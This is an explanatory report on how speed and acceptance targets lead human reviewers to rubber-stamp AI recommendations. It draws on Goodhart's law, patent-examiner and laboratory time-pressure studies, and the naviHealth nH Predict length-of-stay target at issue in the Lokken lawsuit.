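# How speed and acceptance targets affect human review of AI recommendations

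## What are speed and acceptance targets, and why would they distort review?

Organisations that use AI systems to help decide loans, insurance claims, rents, benefit payments or software changes often require a member of staff to accept or reject each recommendation before it takes effect. They usually do this because the system makes mistakes and because somebody should answer for the result.

Managers may measure these staff's work against speed or adherence targets. A speed target is a required number of cases per hour or day, or a maximum time per case. An adherence target rates staff by how closely their decisions match the system's output, and the simplest kind is a required acceptance rate. Both favour accepting the system's recommendation, which is usually quicker than objecting to it and always counts as agreement. If the pressure is strong enough, staff may start rubber-stamping,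 which means accepting recommendations without a check that could have led to a different answer.

### The review queue

A lender might use an AI system to screen loan applications. The system reads each applicant's file and produces a recommendation, such as "decline", perhaps with a score and a line of explanation. The case then joins a queue. A reviewer, whose approval the recommendation needs, opens the case and sees the file and the recommendation side by side. The reviewer can accept the recommendation with a click or override it, which means rejecting or changing it. Overriding often requires a typed reason. The software records when the reviewer opened and closed the case and whether they accepted or overrode the recommendation. At the end of the week, a dashboard totals these records for each reviewer.

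The dashboard doesn't show whether the decisions were right. A bad loan can take years to default, and when the lender wrongly declines an applicant, the applicant borrows elsewhere or gives up, so the lender never learns of the mistake. With very few outcomes available today, the manager relies on the dashboard's many counts.

The most obvious speed target is the number of cases a reviewer completes per hour. Time per case, which some dashboards label "dwell time", measures the same thing, since twenty cases an hour leaves three minutes for each. There are legitimate reasons to track these numbers. Applicants are waiting, reviewers cost money, and a reviewer who takes four times as long as everyone else may need help.

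The acceptance rate is the share of recommendations that reviewers let through unchanged. Critics tend to understate the case for watching it. Suppose tests show that the system is right in 95 cases out of 100. A reviewer who overrides 33 recommendations in a typical batch of 100 must be wrong at least 28 times. Adherence is a looser measure, useful when the recommendation is a number. For example, a manager might count how many loans a reviewer set within 2% of the amount the system proposed. The lender presumably bought the system because it was more accurate or more consistent than its staff, so every departure from its recommendations puts some of that gain at risk.

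The same counts can also protect reviewers. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a document for Australia's industry department, advise organisations to track approvals per hour, dwell time and override rate as signs of overload. They recommend slowing the system down, pausing its low-priority work or adding people when the load on reviewers passes a set limit. Managers using the counts this way would treat a high number of approvals per hour as a warning, while managers with a speed target would treat the same number as an achievement.

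### Goodhart's law and Campbell's law

Economists met this problem in monetary policy. By the early 1970s they had estimated statistical relationships between the stock of money and the rest of the economy, and central banks began to use them to guide policy. By 1975 many of the relationships had broken down. Charles Goodhart, then an economist at the Bank of England, later described this in an account that a blog reposted as *goodharts law* (2018). He wrote that the oil shock and the inflation of 1973–74 could explain some of the breakdown, but that it seemed most extreme in whichever measure of money a country had chosen as its target.

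Goodhart said at a July 1975 conference in Sydney that any observed statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon ...". The Reserve Bank of Australia published the conference papers the next year. The best-known version comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's *‘Improving ratings’* (1997), a paper on audit in British universities: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Her version is catchier but a little too strong, since a measure under pressure can get worse without becoming worthless.

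The American social scientist Donald Campbell had been making a similar point since about 1969. Under Campbell's law, the more a number counts in social decisions, the more pressure people come under to corrupt it, and the more it distorts the activity it is supposed to monitor. For human review, the distortion is more worrying than the corrupted number, because it is worse to have reviewers who have stopped reviewing than a misleading dashboard. In one of Campbell's examples, which resembles a review queue, an employment office rated its staff by the number of cases they handled, and the staff responded with quick, ineffective interviews.

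### Four ways for an acceptance rate to go wrong

"Goodhart's law" covers several failures that call for different remedies. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) separate four of them in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*. They describe someone who has a goal but cannot observe it directly, and so optimises a proxy instead. For the lender, the goal is correct final decisions and the proxy is the acceptance rate. As before, we assume that the system is wrong in 5 cases out of 100 on average.

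The regressional variant comes from noise. A proxy equals the goal plus some error, so selecting the highest values of the proxy also selects large errors. If 200 reviewers each handle 100 cases a week and override every wrong recommendation and no others, their acceptance rates will still differ, because some batches contain more mistakes than others. In a typical week, about seven of them will reach 99% or higher by luck alone. A manager who gives bonuses to the reviewers with the highest rates would be rewarding them for getting batches with few mistakes. Manheim and Garrabrant point out that no choice of metric avoids this effect entirely, though here a longer record for each reviewer would shrink it.

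Extremal failure, in which a proxy tracks the goal well over its ordinary range but not at the extremes, is worse. Suppose 5 of every 100 recommendations are wrong. If reviewers currently accept 80%, at least 15 of their 20 overrides per 100 are mistakes, and raising the acceptance rate will probably improve decisions. This stops being true at 95%. A reviewer who accepts 99 of the 100 has let through at least 4 of the 5 wrong ones, and one who accepts all 100 has let through all 5. A manager who sees the acceptance rate rise steadily from 80% to 100% cannot tell from the rate alone when decisions started getting worse.

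Causal failure comes from the manager's own action, and merely observing the acceptance rate would not cause it. Across the lender's branches, high acceptance may well go with good decisions, because a system that suits a branch's customers produces both. A manager who notices the correlation might then raise acceptance directly, for instance by making "accept" the default button. The rate goes up, but the system is no better, so the decisions don't improve and the correlation that justified the change disappears.

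In the adversarial variant, the person being measured causes the damage. Reviewers want to keep their jobs and go home on time, and once their pay depends on the acceptance rate, they also want that rate to be high. Manheim and Garrabrant model the agent's new goal as the old goal plus the regulator's metric. They call the result a cobra effect, after a possibly legendary story in which a bounty on dead cobras in colonial India led people to breed cobras. A reviewer can keep the acceptance rate high by accepting doubtful cases, passing difficult files to a colleague, or raising concerns in chat messages that the dashboard doesn't count. This doesn't require bad faith, because someone with forty cases left and a ranking on Friday will find reasons to think the system is probably right.

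A recent field study shows how quickly employees adapt to a numerical target, although the target was for using AI and not for agreeing with it. *When Less Is More* (Gong, Hou and colleagues, 2026) examines a Chinese medical-device company that required about 5,000 employees to send its internal AI assistant at least 200 queries a month. The company warned those who fell short and fined repeat offenders about 2% of their monthly pay. Among employees who used the assistant at all, 12% sent exactly 200 queries and 95% sent no more than 220. About 31% of the queries were repeats or had nothing to do with work.

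The company later halved the target. Its branches switched at different times, so the researchers could compare employees under the two targets in the same month. Queries fell by 30%, and repeated or off-task queries made up about 90% of that fall. Monthly sales per salesperson rose by 7%. An acceptance target could be even easier to game, because a click takes less work than a query and leaves no text to inspect.

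### Bias, trust and pressure

A high acceptance rate can have at least three causes, and writers on human oversight often confuse them. The first is automation bias, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes as over-reliance on automated outputs while discounting contradictory information. This bias doesn't require an incentive. The second is justified trust, where the reviewer knows the system is good and is right to accept its recommendations. The third is pressure from targets.

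Suppose a reviewer has looked at a case and thinks the chance that the recommendation is wrong is *p*. Correcting a wrong recommendation gains one unit and overriding a right one loses one unit, so the reviewer should override whenever *p* is above 50%. Now suppose that, under a target, the reviewer personally loses half a unit for each override, through lost time or a lower ranking. Overriding is then worthwhile for the reviewer only if *p* − (1 − *p*) is greater than 0.5, so *p* must be above 75%. A reviewer who thinks a recommendation is 60% likely to be wrong will override it without the target but accept it with the target.

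Pressure raises the threshold for an override and can leave the reviewer's opinion of the case unchanged. Automation bias leaves the threshold where it is but pushes *p* below what the evidence in the file supports. When trust is justified, *p* is low because the evidence supports a low value. A tight speed target can work in two ways at once. An override takes minutes that the reviewer doesn't have, and a reviewer with no time to read the file must rely on the system's general record, which puts *p* at 5% for every case, including the ones the system got wrong.

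Acceptance is therefore poor evidence of trust. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) says that trust guides the intention to rely on a system, but the act of relying also depends on things like saving time and reducing workload. Finding out why reviewers accept recommendations requires observing more than the acceptance rate.

Justified trust shows in how a reviewer's acceptance varies with the quality of the recommendations. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) takes from older research on automation the idea that good reliance is calibrated, meaning that trust matches the system's actual reliability in the situation at hand. Two rates measure calibration. The catch rate is the share of wrong recommendations that a reviewer overrides, and the false override rate is the share of correct recommendations that a reviewer overrides.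 An organisation can estimate the catch rate with seeded errors, which are wrong recommendations with a known right answer that it deliberately places in the queue. A reviewer with justified trust should have a high catch rate and a low false override rate, and should accept less often on the kinds of case where the system is weak. The overall acceptance rate can't show whether trust is justified, because very different reviewers can have the same rate.

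Researchers measure automation bias by recording a person's own judgement before showing the system's output, then counting the cases in which the person abandons a correct judgement for a wrong recommendation. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a paper on AI advice in pathology, adopts this method from an earlier review of the field because it separates automation bias from other errors of reasoning. The test has to run with no target in force, so that if people still abandon correct answers, targets cannot be the reason.

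One way to detect pressure is to change the target while keeping the system and the cases the same. Trust in the system and automation bias then have no reason to change, so any change in acceptance comes from the target, directly or indirectly. Asking reviewers privately whether they agreed with the recommendations they accepted also helps. Biased reviewers sincerely agree, whereas reviewers under pressure will sometimes say they thought a recommendation was wrong.

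Almog (2025), in *Barriers to AI Adoption*, ran a similar experiment and found the opposite effect. Almog hired 450 freelancers to categorise images with AI recommendations, and told them that an evaluator's ratings would decide who got better-paid work afterwards. The evaluator saw every worker's accuracy, but for some workers also saw how often they had changed an answer to match the AI. Those workers switched to the AI's answer in 26.2% of cases, against 30.5% for the rest, and were less accurate (76.4% against 79.1%). They apparently feared that following the AI would look like a lack of confidence in their own judgement. No one had set them a target for agreement, so the experiment did not measure how strong the effect of such a target would be. It does show that being measured can change acceptance even when the AI and the task stay the same, and that the direction depends on what people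 think the evaluator wants to see.

Outside experiments, the causes of rising approval are harder to separate. Reviewers who approve more of a system's work over time may be learning that the system is good, or they may be getting used to saying yes. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026), a study of people who review code written by AI agents, used the effort reviewers put into their comments to distinguish between these explanations, and concluded that habituation fitted better than trust alone. Effort is a useful but imperfect clue, because a reviewer with good reason to trust a system may sensibly inspect less.

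The causes can also reinforce each other. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the strength of automation bias appears to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are for the result, and a manager who sets targets influences all three. In theory, time pressure increases reviewers' mental load and makes them rely more on the machine, but the experiments discussed in *Stuck on Suggestions* had conflicting results, and the effect may depend on the task.

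## Does less time per case lead to more approvals?

A speed target threatens careful review only when it leaves reviewers too little time for it. Naito (2026) states this condition as an inequality in *Flow-by-Flow*, a theoretical paper on institutions that receive ever more AI-written material. Suppose V recommendations arrive each day, a careful check of one takes L minutes, and the reviewers have C minutes a day in total. They can check everything carefully only if V × L ≤ C.

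A reviewer who has 400 minutes a day and needs 4 minutes per case can check 100 cases properly. If the target is 200, the reviewer has time to check only half. Suppose 10 of the 200 recommendations are wrong and a careful check catches 80% of errors. With the 800 minutes needed to check every case, the reviewer would catch 8 errors and let 2 through. With 400 minutes, a reviewer who checks a random half and approves the rest would come across about 5 of the errors, catch 4, and let 6 through, three times as many.

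If the reviewer never overrides a correct recommendation, the dashboard will show overrides falling from 8 to 4 and the acceptance rate rising from 96% to 98%. Naito generalizes this to V recommendations, each with a probability p of being wrong. If reviewers detect a fraction d of the errors, they catch V × p × d errors on average and miss V × p × (1 − d). A manager who sees only the detected errors can't tell whether d or p has fallen.

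Instead of carefully checking a random half of the cases, reviewers could spend 2 minutes on every case. If it takes 3 minutes just to read the file, a 2-minute check may catch almost nothing. If most errors are visible on the first page, it might catch 6 of the 10 wrong recommendations, which is more than careful checks of a random half would catch. Reviewers could also choose the cases that look risky. If 8 of the 10 wrong recommendations are in the riskier half, careful checks of that half will catch between 6 and 7.

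People do seem to choose which cases to check more closely, at least by their own account. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), users of AI agents said they checked more when the stakes seemed high and less when they were short of time or confident in the AI. Under time pressure, they put finishing the task ahead of understanding how the AI had produced its output. But some accounts suggested that people could check less without noticing at the time, and people who don't know they are skipping cases can't choose sensibly which ones to skip.

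The inequality is a simplification, which Naito calls an uncalibrated hypothesis about institutional capacity. L can fall with training and better tools, and C can rise with hiring. But hiring delays a shortfall less than one might hope when the queue keeps growing, as queues of AI-written code have. Naito calculates that if the total workload grows by 30% a year and capacity is otherwise flat, doubling capacity postpones the shortfall by only 2.6 years.

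### Why reviewers accept the cases they can't check

The reviewer could leave the 100 cases there is no time to review until tomorrow, but the target counts completed cases. Rejecting them all would stop 5 wrong recommendations but override 95 correct ones, while accepting them all would get 95 right and 5 wrong. A conscientious reviewer who has to decide without looking should therefore accept them, and a less conscientious one will accept them anyway to avoid the extra work of an override.

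This argument assumes that the system is usually right and that reviewers have to justify only their disagreements. If they had to write a paragraph in support of every acceptance and could reject with a click, time pressure might well lead them to reject more recommendations. Accepting a recommendation is also different from approving an application, because a reviewer in a hurry declines a loan when the system recommends declining it.

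### What happened when patent examiners lost time

The most informative evidence from real work predates current AI systems. Frakes and Wasserman (2017), in *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant Invalid Patents?*, studied examiners at the US Patent Office, who decide whether an invention is new and non-obvious enough to deserve a patent. The law presumes that an application qualifies, so an examiner has to grant it unless they can find and state a reason to reject it.

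Finding a reason to reject an application takes time. An examiner spends 19 hours on an average application, much of it searching earlier patents and publications for anything that already contains the invention or makes it obvious. The office allots hours for each application based on the technology and the examiner's pay grade, and enforces them with a quota that it checks every two weeks. Each promotion cuts the hours by roughly 10 to 15%, presumably because senior staff should be faster. At GS-14, the top grade in the study, examiners have about half the time they had at GS-7.

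Frakes and Wasserman matched the records of 1.4 million applications that the office had decided by July 2012 with staff rosters covering about 9,000 examiners. They then followed individual examiners through their promotions and compared how often each one granted patents before and after the time they were allowed fell. The table shows the hours allowed in artificial intelligence, one of the most complex fields, beside the change in grant rates across all fields.

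| Pay grade | Hours per application (AI field) | Change in grant rate since GS-7, in percentage points | Same, adjusting for years of experience |
|---|---|---|---|
| GS-7 | 45.1 | – | – |
| GS-9 | 39.5 | +3.8 | +2.6 |
| GS-11 | 35.1 | +7.7 | +3.3 |
| GS-12 | 31.6 | +11.5 | +4.9 |
| GS-13 | 27.5 | +14.8 | +6.6 |
| GS-13, can sign some decisions alone | 25.3 | +16.8 | +8.4 |
| GS-14 | 23.4 | +18.6 | +10.3 |

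The office granted 68% of all the applications in the sample, so a rise of 10 to 19 points is large.

A promotion changes more than the time an examiner has for each application, and much of the paper examines other possible explanations for the rise in grant rates. One is that the office promotes lenient examiners. Comparing each examiner's decisions at different grades removes any fixed differences in leniency, and the examiners who were promoted fastest had lower grant rates than the rest. Senior examiners might also get better applications, but supervisors generally assign applications at random within a technology group. As a check, Frakes and Wasserman looked at two things that an examiner can't influence: whether the applicant was a large organisation, and whether it had already filed in Europe or Japan. Neither changed much with the examiner's grade.

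Experience is a more serious alternative explanation, since people may become more relaxed about a job the longer they do it. But promotions don't follow a fixed timetable, so the two effects can be separated. Grant rates jumped at each promotion, and in each of the senior grades they eventually fell if the examiner stayed long enough. Examiners who had been at GS-14 for nine years or more had grant rates over 5 percentage points lower than when they first reached that grade. Higher pay doesn't explain the pattern either, because examiners also get raises within a grade, with no cut in the time allowed per case, and their grant rates don't keep rising with those raises.

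Weaker supervision is the hardest explanation to dismiss. Examiners gain formal authority to sign decisions alone only at the last two promotions in the table. Grant rates rose at the earlier promotions too, but supervisors may have relaxed informally before then. Frakes and Wasserman reply that rejections for obviousness fell the most, and these take the longest and require an examiner to piece together several earlier documents. This doesn't rule out weaker supervision, since an examiner who was slacking would probably drop the hardest work first as well. Their stronger reply is that supervision could explain the pattern only if supervisors suddenly became less strict at each promotion and then slowly became stricter over the following years, which would be an odd way to manage examiners.

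Frakes and Wasserman tested whether the extra grants were good inventions that junior examiners would have wrongly rejected. They used about 172,000 US patents whose owners had also applied to the European and Japanese patent offices, which apply similar standards and spend more on each application. Patents granted at GS-14 were 7 percentage points less likely to have succeeded at both foreign offices than patents granted at GS-7. This suggests that the extra grants were worse than average, although foreign decisions are an imperfect measure and can't prove that any particular patent is invalid. Frakes and Wasserman estimate that the US patent office would issue 40,000 to 45,000 fewer patents a year if every examiner had as much time per application as a GS-7.

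No AI system advised these examiners, so the study is evidence about reviewers of AI recommendations only by analogy. The analogy is good in one respect: when these trained professionals had less time, they more often chose the one of their two options that needed no justification, including in cases where it was probably wrong. Their growing experience did not make up for the lost time.

The size of the effect is much less likely to carry over. Patent examiners rejected about a third of applications, so many rejections could become grants. If an AI system is wrong 5% of the time, a perfect reviewer already accepts 95% of its recommendations, and the rate can rise by only 5 points. That small rise would be the most harm a speed target could do, since the reviewer would then be accepting every error. Examiners also have reason to be suspicious because the applicant wants the patent, while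 a reviewer may see an AI system as neutral and be more willing to defer to it. On the other hand, a hurried reviewer can rely on a recommendation that is usually right, which examiners could not do.

Officials who decide benefit or asylum claims may also have case quotas. A rise in their approvals would be harder to interpret without the conditions that made the patent study possible: random assignment, stepwise cuts in time per case, and another office's opinion of the same case.

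### Experiments with an AI recommendation on the screen

Laboratory experiments can fill gaps left by the patent study, but their stakes are low and their sessions are short. In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2023) asked people recruited online to prescribe medicines to sick aliens. Each case was a logic puzzle with a list of symptoms, a set of rules and several medicines to choose from. The AI recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, a correct but inferior one 20% of the time, and a wrong one 20% of the time.

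The researchers created time pressure with two clocks. One counted down the whole session, and the other counted down a recommended 60 seconds for each alien, turning orange and then red before running into negative numbers. Because participants could go over the 60 seconds, the set-up is more like a workplace speed target than a hard cut-off would be. However, participants had little at stake beyond a $3 bonus for the best performer in each group.

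In the larger of two experiments, 316 people worked for 20 minutes with or without the clocks. Among those who saw the AI's recommendation as soon as a case opened, the clocks cut the average time per case from 76 seconds to 41. The share of wrong or inferior recommendations they accepted rose from 41% to 59%. This is the clearest experimental evidence that time pressure makes people accept bad recommendations, though some of those recommendations were for medicines that would have worked.

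Under time pressure, overall accuracy (with half credit for choosing an inferior medicine) fell only from 77% to 74% for people with the AI's help, compared with a fall from 66% to 51% for people working without it. Following the AI was a sensible way to save time on average, but it also let the AI's mistakes through. In the queue example above, halving the time halved the number of errors caught. Here, time per case fell by almost half but the share of errors caught fell by less than a third, perhaps because people gave up their least useful checks first.

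Other participants had to answer before they saw the recommendation and could then change their minds. In this group, acceptance of wrong or inferior recommendations rose only from 36% to 44%, which Swaroop and colleagues call a marginal increase. Whether people answer before or after seeing the recommendation seems to matter. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025), a paper about AI support in medical emergencies, compares two older experiments that help to explain why. Rastogi and colleagues showed people the AI's prediction at the start, and those with more time were more likely to move far enough away from it when it was wrong. Cao and colleagues asked people for their own decision first, and those with more time were more likely to switch to the AI's answer.

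So more time reduced reliance on the AI in one experiment and increased it in the other. Anchoring could explain both results. In anchoring, people start from the first answer they meet and adjust away from it. Adjusting takes time, so haste would keep them close to where they started. In an ordinary review queue, the recommendation is on the screen when the case opens, so reviewers start from the system's answer and a speed target should raise acceptance. If reviewers have to give their own judgement first, rushing the final step might lower acceptance of both good and bad recommendations.

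It also matters which step is shortened. In *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025) asked 129 members of the public whether two photographs, shown for 2, 5 or 10 seconds, were of the same person. Participants gave an answer, saw the decision of a simulated facial recognition system that they knew to be 92.3% accurate, and then gave a final answer with no time limit. They changed their answers in 17.7% of cases after seeing the photographs for 2 seconds and in 14.8% after 10 seconds.

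This increase could have come from worse first answers rather than from pressure making participants more trusting. A short look makes first answers less accurate, so they disagree more often with a good system and participants have more answers to change. Confidence also played a part. On pairs that the system got wrong, participants who had called their first answer a guess switched to the system's answer 33% of the time, compared with 6.7% for those who had been definite.

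Hua and colleagues predicted that shorter viewing times would make people accept more of the system's errors, but found no significant effect. When the system was wrong, accuracy dropped after people saw its answer, by 44% of its starting level after a 2-second look and by 31% after a 10-second look. But the system made only two errors at each viewing time, so the difference could easily be chance. Averaged over first and final answers, accuracy on the pairs the system got wrong did fall as viewing time shrank. This also matters to an organisation, because reviewers who don't notice an error will let it through.

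These participants were far from accepting every recommendation. Even after a 10-second look, their final accuracy was 79.8%, while accepting every recommendation would have scored 92.3%. They missed most of the system's few errors and overrode many of its correct answers.

Professionals may behave differently from the public. *Stuck on Suggestions* tested 28 pathology experts, who estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI's estimate on the screen. In each round, they had a 10-second countdown for half of the images. The researchers scored reliance on the AI from 0 (ignoring its estimate) to 1 (adopting it). Reliance rose from 0.48 without the countdown to 0.54 with it.

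Wrong advice led the experts to abandon a correct judgement 19 times in 280 without the countdown and 19 times in 280 with it. An estimate counted as correct if it fell on the right side of 25%, a threshold that matters for DNA sequencing. The errors in these cases were larger with the countdown, averaging 27.8 percentage points against 19.4 without it. With so few cases, neither result is secure, and the study could have missed a real difference of a few percentage points in the rate. The researchers add that time pressure in a clinic usually comes from the number of cases waiting rather than a countdown, so their experts may not have behaved as they would at work.

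A companion paper, *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (2024), gives almost the same rise in reliance, from 0.49 to 0.55. It appears to use the same 560 judgements, so it shouldn't count as a second confirmation.

The pathology result points to an effect that an acceptance rate would miss. When the recommendation is a number, such as a price or a loan amount, time pressure can move the reviewer's figure closer to the system's without increasing the number of recommendations accepted outright. A dashboard that counts only unchanged recommendations would show as many overrides as before, even though reviewers were making slightly smaller changes.

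Whether reviewers should rely more on the AI when time is short depends on how much their own judgement has suffered. *The PERFORM Study* put clinical questions to doctors training in obstetrics and gynaecology and, separately, to language models. Time limits cut the doctors' accuracy from 73.2% to 49.6%. The models' accuracy fell from 76.9% to 67.5%, a smaller drop that could be due to chance. Neither group advised the other, but at those accuracy rates a rushed doctor would do well to defer to a model. The hospital would still lose the independent check it wanted from the doctor.

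The smaller experiment by Swaroop and colleagues suggests that these effects could be hard to measure in a workplace. Its 159 participants worked four five-minute shifts, with the clocks alternately on and off. Those who saw the recommendation first accepted 51% of wrong or inferior recommendations with the clocks off and 56% with them on, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. However, people who had worked against the clocks stayed fast after the clocks disappeared. They seemed to have learned a quick way of doing the task and kept using it, which is why the larger experiment tested each person under only one condition.

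A manager might suspend a speed target for a week to see whether acceptance falls. If reviewers carry their habits over, as these participants did, acceptance would change little, and the manager might conclude that the target had been harmless. A safer test would compare reviewers who work under the target with new reviewers who have never had one.

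## What happened when insurers measured staff against an algorithm?

The best-documented adherence target comes from American health insurance. In 2022 and 2023, a company owned by the insurer UnitedHealth Group measured its staff by how closely the length of patients' nursing home stays matched an algorithm's forecast. Ross and Herman (2023) reported this in a series for STAT, a health news outlet, using internal documents and interviews with former employees.

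The company, naviHealth, manages the care of patients who have left hospital but aren't ready to go home. It works for Medicare Advantage plans, which are private alternatives to Medicare, the US government's insurance for people over 65 and people with disabilities. Traditional Medicare typically covers up to 100 days in a nursing home after a three-day hospital stay, but only while the patient needs skilled care, so someone has to decide when a plan should stop paying.

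### From a forecast to a target

naviHealth's algorithm, nH Predict, takes a patient's diagnosis, age, living situation and physical function and looks for similar people in a database of 6 million past patients. It then estimates how long the patient will stay, what care they will need and when they will leave. For a man in his 80s with a broken shoulder, heart failure, kidney disease and diabetes, it gave an estimate of 17 days.

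Case managers, who are mostly nurses and therapists, collect the medical records and run the algorithm. As the projected date approaches, they either press for more care or recommend ending payment. According to Ross and Herman, one of naviHealth's physicians then makes the final decision. UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) describes case managers, whom it calls care coordinators, as having a little more power. They can approve extra days themselves, but only a physician can refuse extra days. About 1,500 coordinators work on continuing stays, and naviHealth has about 122 physicians for all its reviews.

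In 2022, naviHealth told case managers to keep stays within 3% of the days nH Predict had projected. In 2023, it cut the margin to less than 1%. The target applied to a case manager's patients as a group, so if the algorithm projected a total of 100 days for ten patients, they could stay 101 days between them. One patient could stay five days over if the other nine left a total of four days early. A patient's extra days could therefore depend on who else the case manager was handling.

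One case manager had 27 patients, and in one recent week had 40. At 17 days each, 27 patients would have 459 days in total. The 1% allowance would be less than five days, which a single case of pneumonia could use up. The 2023 goal also counted "short stays", in which patients quickly returned to hospital or chose to recover at home. If their unused days counted in full, a patient who went back to hospital after 3 of 17 days would free 14 days for the case manager's other patients, even though returning to hospital is a poor outcome.

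Former employees said they could be disciplined and possibly fired for missing the target, whether or not Medicare's rules justified the extra days. One, occupational therapist Amber Lynch, said her supervisors held her first to 3% and then to 1%. naviHealth fired her in the spring of 2023 for missing her performance goals. These included both the length-of-stay target and paperwork deadlines, so her dismissal doesn't show whether missing the target alone would have got someone fired. Lynch and two other former case managers said most of their requests for longer stays failed.

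UnitedHealth denied that naviHealth "uses or incentivizes employees to use a tool to deny care". It said that physicians make adverse decisions using Medicare's criteria, and that it doesn't judge employees solely on how closely they adhere to the projected stay. A naviHealth spokesperson said the 1% target was one of several metrics and was based on company-wide data. The spokesperson said that if a case manager missed the target, supervisors would look more closely at the reasons, but they would not apply the target to an individual patient.

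The target is well established, since it appears in internal documents and the company disputes only how it was used. The evidence about what happened when staff missed it is weaker. It comes from a few former employees, most of them anonymous, and Ross and Herman had no figures for how many stays the target shortened. Internal messages from 2021, before the documented targets, give the employees' account some support. Staff complained in them that physicians were ending payment for patients who still needed intravenous antibiotics, and a supervisor replied that one physician "isn't necessarily reading and looking at everything we're doing". A naviHealth manager told the reporters that the company knew of no such complaints and trained its physicians to read every document in a case.

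### Why a good forecast can make a bad target

Several former employees thought nH Predict was useful for understanding patients and planning their care, and objected only to how managers applied it. They could be right even if the forecasts were accurate on average. (naviHealth could not point to any peer-reviewed study of whether they were.)

Suppose patients with a 17-day forecast stay 17 days on average when nobody pushes them. Individual stays will vary, because some patients catch infections and others recover quickly. Suppose the standard deviation is 8 days. A case manager with 27 patients at a time would see about 580 in a year, for a total of 9,860 days. The standard deviation of that total is 8 × √580, or about 193 days, which is 2% of the total.

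A case manager who let every patient stay exactly as long as they needed would then exceed the forecast by more than 3% in about 6% of years, and by more than 1% in about 30% of years. In a single month, with about 48 patients, the total would exceed the forecast by more than 1% about 44% of the time. naviHealth's internal presentation broke the results down by month. The 8 days is an assumption, but any realistic figure would make a 1% margin very tight for one person.

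The 1% figure makes much more sense for the whole company. Across 100,000 patients, the same variation between individuals would move the total by only about 0.15%, so a 1% overshoot would mean that the forecasts had drifted, patients were sicker or discharges were slow. The spokesperson's remark about company-wide data may explain where the number came from, but it doesn't justify including it in one employee's performance goals, where much of what it measures is luck.

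Case managers could influence how long a patient stayed. Some patients are well enough to leave but are waiting for a ramp, a home carer or safety equipment, and a forecast helps staff arrange these in time. One former case manager supported the algorithm for this reason, saying that patients generally want to go home and are less likely to catch an infection there. Nursing homes also have a history of keeping patients longer than necessary because they earn more that way. A target could usefully push case managers to reduce these delays.

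But case managers can't make patients heal faster, so once the avoidable delays are gone, the only way to bring a long stay back to the forecast is to stop paying for it. Lynch recalled a 78-year-old man who couldn't manage the stairs in his home when his projected date arrived after knee surgery. Her manager told her to ask whether the nursing home had taught him to go up and down them while sitting. The nursing home's director of rehabilitation replied that this would not be safe.

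A limit on total extra days is also hardest on the patients whose forecasts most underestimated the care they needed. Patients who recover early leave without a dispute, so those who need an override are mostly sicker than the forecast assumed. The biostatistician Ruth Etzioni told Ross and Herman that staff cannot know at admission what will happen to a patient later.

The average itself may be too low. Ziad Obermeyer, a physician who studies bias in algorithms, pointed out that the length of a stay depends on more than the patient's biology. Some past patients left because they couldn't pay or had poor insurance, and an algorithm trained on their stays would treat those departures as normal. If naviHealth's database takes in stays that the company cut short, later forecasts could become even shorter, and they would look accurate because staff had ended stays to match them. The company says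 the database includes other Medicare Advantage members but hasn't disclosed enough to show whether it also includes the shortened stays.

### The lawsuit over who decides

UnitedHealth's main defence is that only physicians refuse care, and that they do so without relying on nH Predict. Even if this is true, the target could still contribute to refusals. The company says a case manager can approve more days without involving a physician. A case manager who is already over the target has a reason to refer the case instead, and the physician may then refuse the days without looking at the forecast. Case managers also use nH Predict to help schedule their reviews, so it can influence when a case reaches a physician.

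This division of labour is now at issue in a federal court in Minnesota. In November 2023, the estates of Gene Lokken and another patient sued UnitedHealth and naviHealth, alleging that the companies had used nH Predict in place of medical professionals. They want to represent everyone who lost benefits in this way. In February 2025, Judge John Tunheim dismissed most of the claims because federal Medicare law overrides them. He allowed two to proceed, for breach of contract and breach of the implied duty of good faith. Both depend on UnitedHealth's promise to its members that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make the decisions.

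The next important ruling concerned how UnitedHealth manages its staff. The company had agreed to hand over its criteria for judging physicians but not those for case managers, arguing that case managers don't refuse care. Magistrate Judge Shannon Elkins disagreed in the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026), dated 9 March. She called the case managers' records "directly relevant" and ordered the company to produce documents on performance, pay and discipline for both groups, going back to November 2017. The plaintiffs' request included length-of-stay metrics. These records could show whether case managers were punished for missing the target, which the interviews cannot settle.

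Elkins also ordered documents on the development of nH Predict and on its oversight by UnitedHealth's internal AI Review Board, but not the source code or the data. UnitedHealth got an extension to 29 April. It said it had produced over 60,000 pages in the case, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Judge gives UnitedHealth until April 29 to hand over AI claim denial*. This seems to be a running total, because the company had reported nearly 55,000 pages in February, before the order.

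The order also cites a 2024 Senate investigation, which found that UnitedHealth's denial rate for post-hospital care more than doubled after it began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. But naviHealth brought its own staff and procedures along with the algorithm, and the 3% and 1% targets date from 2022 and 2023, so the rise doesn't show how much any one of these contributed.

The court has not decided whether UnitedHealth broke its contracts. In August 2026, the company asked to add a defence based on federal approval of its plans' rates. The plaintiffs objected that the request came too late (Estate of Gene B. Lokken, *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion for Leave*, 2026). At that point, the expert reports and the motions to certify a class were still to come.

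### Does nH Predict have a 90% error rate?

The most quoted number from the case comes from an allegation in the Estate of Gene B. Lokken's *First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2024) that UnitedHealth knows the nH Predict model "has a 90% error rate". The figure refers to denials reversed on appeal, not to the share of all forecasts that were wrong. According to a news story reposted by the AI Incident Database, the plaintiffs claim that when patients appealed denials based on nH Predict, the company or an administrative law judge reversed more than 90% of them.

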